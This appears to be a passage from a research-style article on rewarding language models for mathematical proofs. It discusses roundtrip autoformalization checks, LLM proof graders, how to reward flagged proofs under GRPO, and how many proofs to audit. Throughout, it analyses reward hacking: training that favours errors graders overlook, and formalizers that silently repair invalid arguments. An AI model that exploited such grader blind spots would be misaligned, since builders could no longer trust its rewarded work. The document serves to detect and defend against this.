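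The paper's own method caught 89.6% of the errors, at 13 times the cost of the direct comparison. It derives test statements from the English, such as expected consequences, and uses Lean to check whether the formal statement implies them. A variant that chooses its tests more carefully did almost as well at four times the cost of the direct comparison. All of these figures come from errors introduced into the Lean, so detection may be harder when the Lean is correct and the English is wrong.

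Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, add a third translation. A model formalizes a text, translates the result back into English and formalizes that English again. A solver checks whether the two formal versions are logically equivalent. They tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 as translators. Each rule is a single statement in first-order logic, and the study includes no proofs, mathematics or Lean.

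At first, 45% to 67% of the rules came back equivalent, depending on the model and the area of law. When the two versions differed, a model identified the faulty translation and redid it, for up to three rounds. This raised the range to 79% to 86%.

To test whether equivalence indicated faithfulness, Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language model to compare each rule with its back-translation. About 16% of the rules that passed the equivalence check had an unrelated or contradictory back-translation, and the rate was 1.4 to 2.5 times as high among those that failed. One of the researchers also read 25 formalizations without knowing the verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed, one had a minor fault, as did 3 of the 11 that had failed. The other 8 that had failed were faithful, so withholding the reward after every failed roundtrip might reject many good translations.

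A more basic weakness of the equivalence check for detecting silent repair is that it never uses the original text. If the formalizer turns 2 × 54 = 118 into 2 × 54 = 108, the back-translation and the second formalization will both contain 108, so the two formalizations will agree and the check will miss the error. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge the same problem when the first formalization drops a condition. In mathematics, equivalence is also too easy to satisfy, because any two provable statements are logically equivalent, even if one is a deep theorem and the other is 0 = 0. The useful comparison for detecting repairs is between the back-translation and the policy's original words.

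### A grader that reads the English proof

A builder can also have a second model grade the informal proof without giving it the Lean code. A repair can't mislead this grader, because the repair appears only in the Lean code. The grader may detect false claims, such as the false reason in proof B, as well as invalid inferences and missing cases, but it can also miss them. Such graders are known to have trouble with hidden premises, as Saldivar and Slivinski's test showed.

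The simplest rule is to reward a proof only if the Lean code compiles and the grader accepts the English. But on theorems where the formalizer can always substitute its own proof, the Lean check adds nothing, and the reward depends only on the grader. Training then favours errors the grader overlooks, so the builder should include the grader when tracking b with planted errors.

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) try to make such a grader more reliable by giving proofs in ordinary language the structure of formal ones. A model first rewrites the proof as a series of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument. In the second stage, called block verification, it checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module cites are correct. Finally, a calibrator compares the reported errors with the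 original proof, dismisses false alarms and gives a verdict. The process can run several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

They compared the method with a model that reads the proof in one go, on three benchmarks:

- Hard2Verify contains 200 model-written proofs for 80 olympiad and Putnam problems, with every step marked as correct or incorrect.
- ArxivMathGradingBench contains 100 research papers with 109 errors that the authors later corrected (an appendix gives the final number of papers as 35).
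- FirstProofGradingBench contains 16 model-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees found 24 errors.

On Hard2Verify, both methods found around 90% of the incorrect steps after eight runs, but block verification wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. On the research papers, it found more of the known errors, though both methods missed roughly 40% of them after eight runs. On FirstProofGradingBench, a single run of block verification found about two thirds of the referees' errors (a recall of 0.66), and 77% of its reports matched one of those errors (a precision of 0.77). The direct grader had a recall of 0.54 and a precision of 0.76. With only 24 errors in total, the gap in recall is about three errors.

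The rewriting stage can also repair a proof. Its instructions forbid silent fixes, and a faithfulness check compares each module with the original and sends discrepancies back for correction. But after three attempts, the system uses the last rewrite even if the check still finds discrepancies. When Barkallah and colleagues removed the faithfulness check on Hard2Verify, accuracy fell only slightly and the cost dropped by about a quarter.

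That effect could be small even if repairs were common, because the calibrator may catch some of the errors that the faithfulness check would have caught. The calibrator also sees the original proof, is instructed not to excuse a gap because the rewrite tried to fill it, and may report errors that the block verifier missed. The recall figures include any errors that the rewriting hid, but Barkallah and colleagues don't report how many there were. On FirstProofGradingBench they reused one rewrite for all the runs to save money, so any repair in it would appear in every run. Builders who can afford it should generate a new rewrite for each run.

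This method uses considerable compute. A solution in Hard2Verify splits into about ten modules, so a single run needs roughly ten verification calls in addition to the rewriting, the faithfulness checks and the calibration. When training requires rewards for thousands of proofs, it makes sense to run this method only on those flagged by a check that uses less compute.

### What reward a flagged proof should get

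Suppose a detector catches 80% of repaired proofs and wrongly flags 5% of valid ones. In the model, 255 valid and 350 invalid proofs out of 1,000 pass when ρs = 0.5. If flagged proofs get no reward, about 242 valid and 70 invalid ones are still rewarded, and the valid share of rewarded proofs rises from 42% to about 78%. Lowering ρs to 0.1 without a detector would give 76%.

The 5% false-positive rate may be too low for detectors that compare the Lean proof with the English one. Of the 255 valid proofs, 45 passed only because the formalizer substituted its own argument. If the detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the other 210, the valid share is 75%, and 46 valid proofs lose their reward instead of 13.

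The effect on the policy depends on what the builder does with the flagged proofs. The table shows the advantages that GRPO would assign in a group of eight proofs where three pass without a flag, two pass but are flagged, and three fail.

| Response to the two flagged proofs | Unflagged passes | Flagged passes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Zero reward | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
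| Half reward | +1.15 | 0 | −1.15 |
| Removal from the group | +1.00 | None | −1.00 |

Giving flagged proofs zero reward discourages them as strongly as failed proofs. That is reasonable in the example above, where 96% of the flagged proofs are invalid. But if the policy improves until 90% of its proofs are valid, a detector with the same error rates will flag almost as many valid proofs as invalid ones, and zero reward will discourage both.

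Giving flagged proofs half reward doesn't reliably produce a partial penalty under GRPO, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Suppose two proofs in a group of eight are flagged. If the other six all fail, the flagged proofs get the same advantage from half a point as from a full point. If the other six all pass without a flag, the flagged proofs get the same advantage as they would from zero. To make the partial penalty dependable, a builder has to apply it after the normalization or use a method that doesn't normalize.

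Partial credit makes more sense for minor errors than for uncertain detections. Barkallah and colleagues' block verifier sorts the problems it finds into genuine gaps, acceptable omissions and errors that a small local change would fix. A builder could give full reward for acceptable omissions, partial reward for local errors and none for genuine gaps.

Removing a flagged proof means leaving it out of both the group average and the update. A false alarm then loses only one training example, so removal is a good choice when the detector is often wrong. But the policy never gets a negative signal for flagged proofs, so removal won't train it to stop writing arguments that the formalizer has to replace.

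The remaining option is to have a more expensive grader or a person check the flagged proofs. Since this check can restore rewards to valid proofs, the first detector can flag more of them. Suppose the detector catches 95% of repaired proofs and flags 20% of valid ones, and the second check judges 90% of the flagged proofs correctly. If the two checks make independent errors, about 250 valid and 51 repaired proofs out of every 1,000 proofs keep their reward, so 83% of the rewarded proofs are valid. The second check must examine 384 of the 1,000.

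For most builders, giving flagged proofs zero reward is a sensible default while invalid proofs are common. Once invalid proofs become rare, false alarms make up more of the flags, and it makes more sense to get a second opinion on flagged proofs. This advice rests on the arithmetic above, since no published training run appears to have compared these responses on repaired proofs.

### How many proofs to audit by hand

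The detector's error rates also need checking against human judgment. In an audit, a mathematician reads a random sample of rewarded proofs and decides whether each English argument is valid before looking at the Lean version. Knowing that a proof passed can make a reader less careful, as it did with *LeanSide*, so the sample should include failed proofs and proofs with planted errors, with the verdicts hidden. The planted errors also show how many mistakes the mathematician misses.

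If a share p of the rewarded proofs contain repairs, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

An audit that finds no repairs in 100 randomly sampled passes therefore bounds the repair rate at about 3%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 proofs without a repair, while a bound of 5% takes only 59. If the auditor finds one repair among the 100, the bound rises to about 4.7%. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues use the same reasoning to conclude from 32 successes in 32 attempts that Theo would solve at least 91.3% of PutnamBench.

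The formula assumes that the auditor recognizes every repair. If the auditor catches only 80% of planted errors, finding no repairs in 100 proofs puts an upper bound of about 3.7% on the true repair rate. This bound applies only to the period the proofs came from, so the builder has to repeat the audit as the policy changes.

Flagged and unflagged passes are worth sampling separately. The flagged sample shows how many valid proofs the detector penalizes, and the unflagged sample shows the invalid ones it misses. With the first detector above, 70 of the 312 unflagged passes are invalid, so an audit of 100 would find about 22.

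The audit should also sample proofs from many theorems. Repairs cluster by theorem, so a hundred proofs of ten theorems provide much less information than one proof each of a hundred theorems. Even when a well-spread audit gives a bound of 3%, there may still be a few theorems on which every flawed proof passes. The empty-proof control shows which theorems these are likely to be, and the builder can audit them separately.
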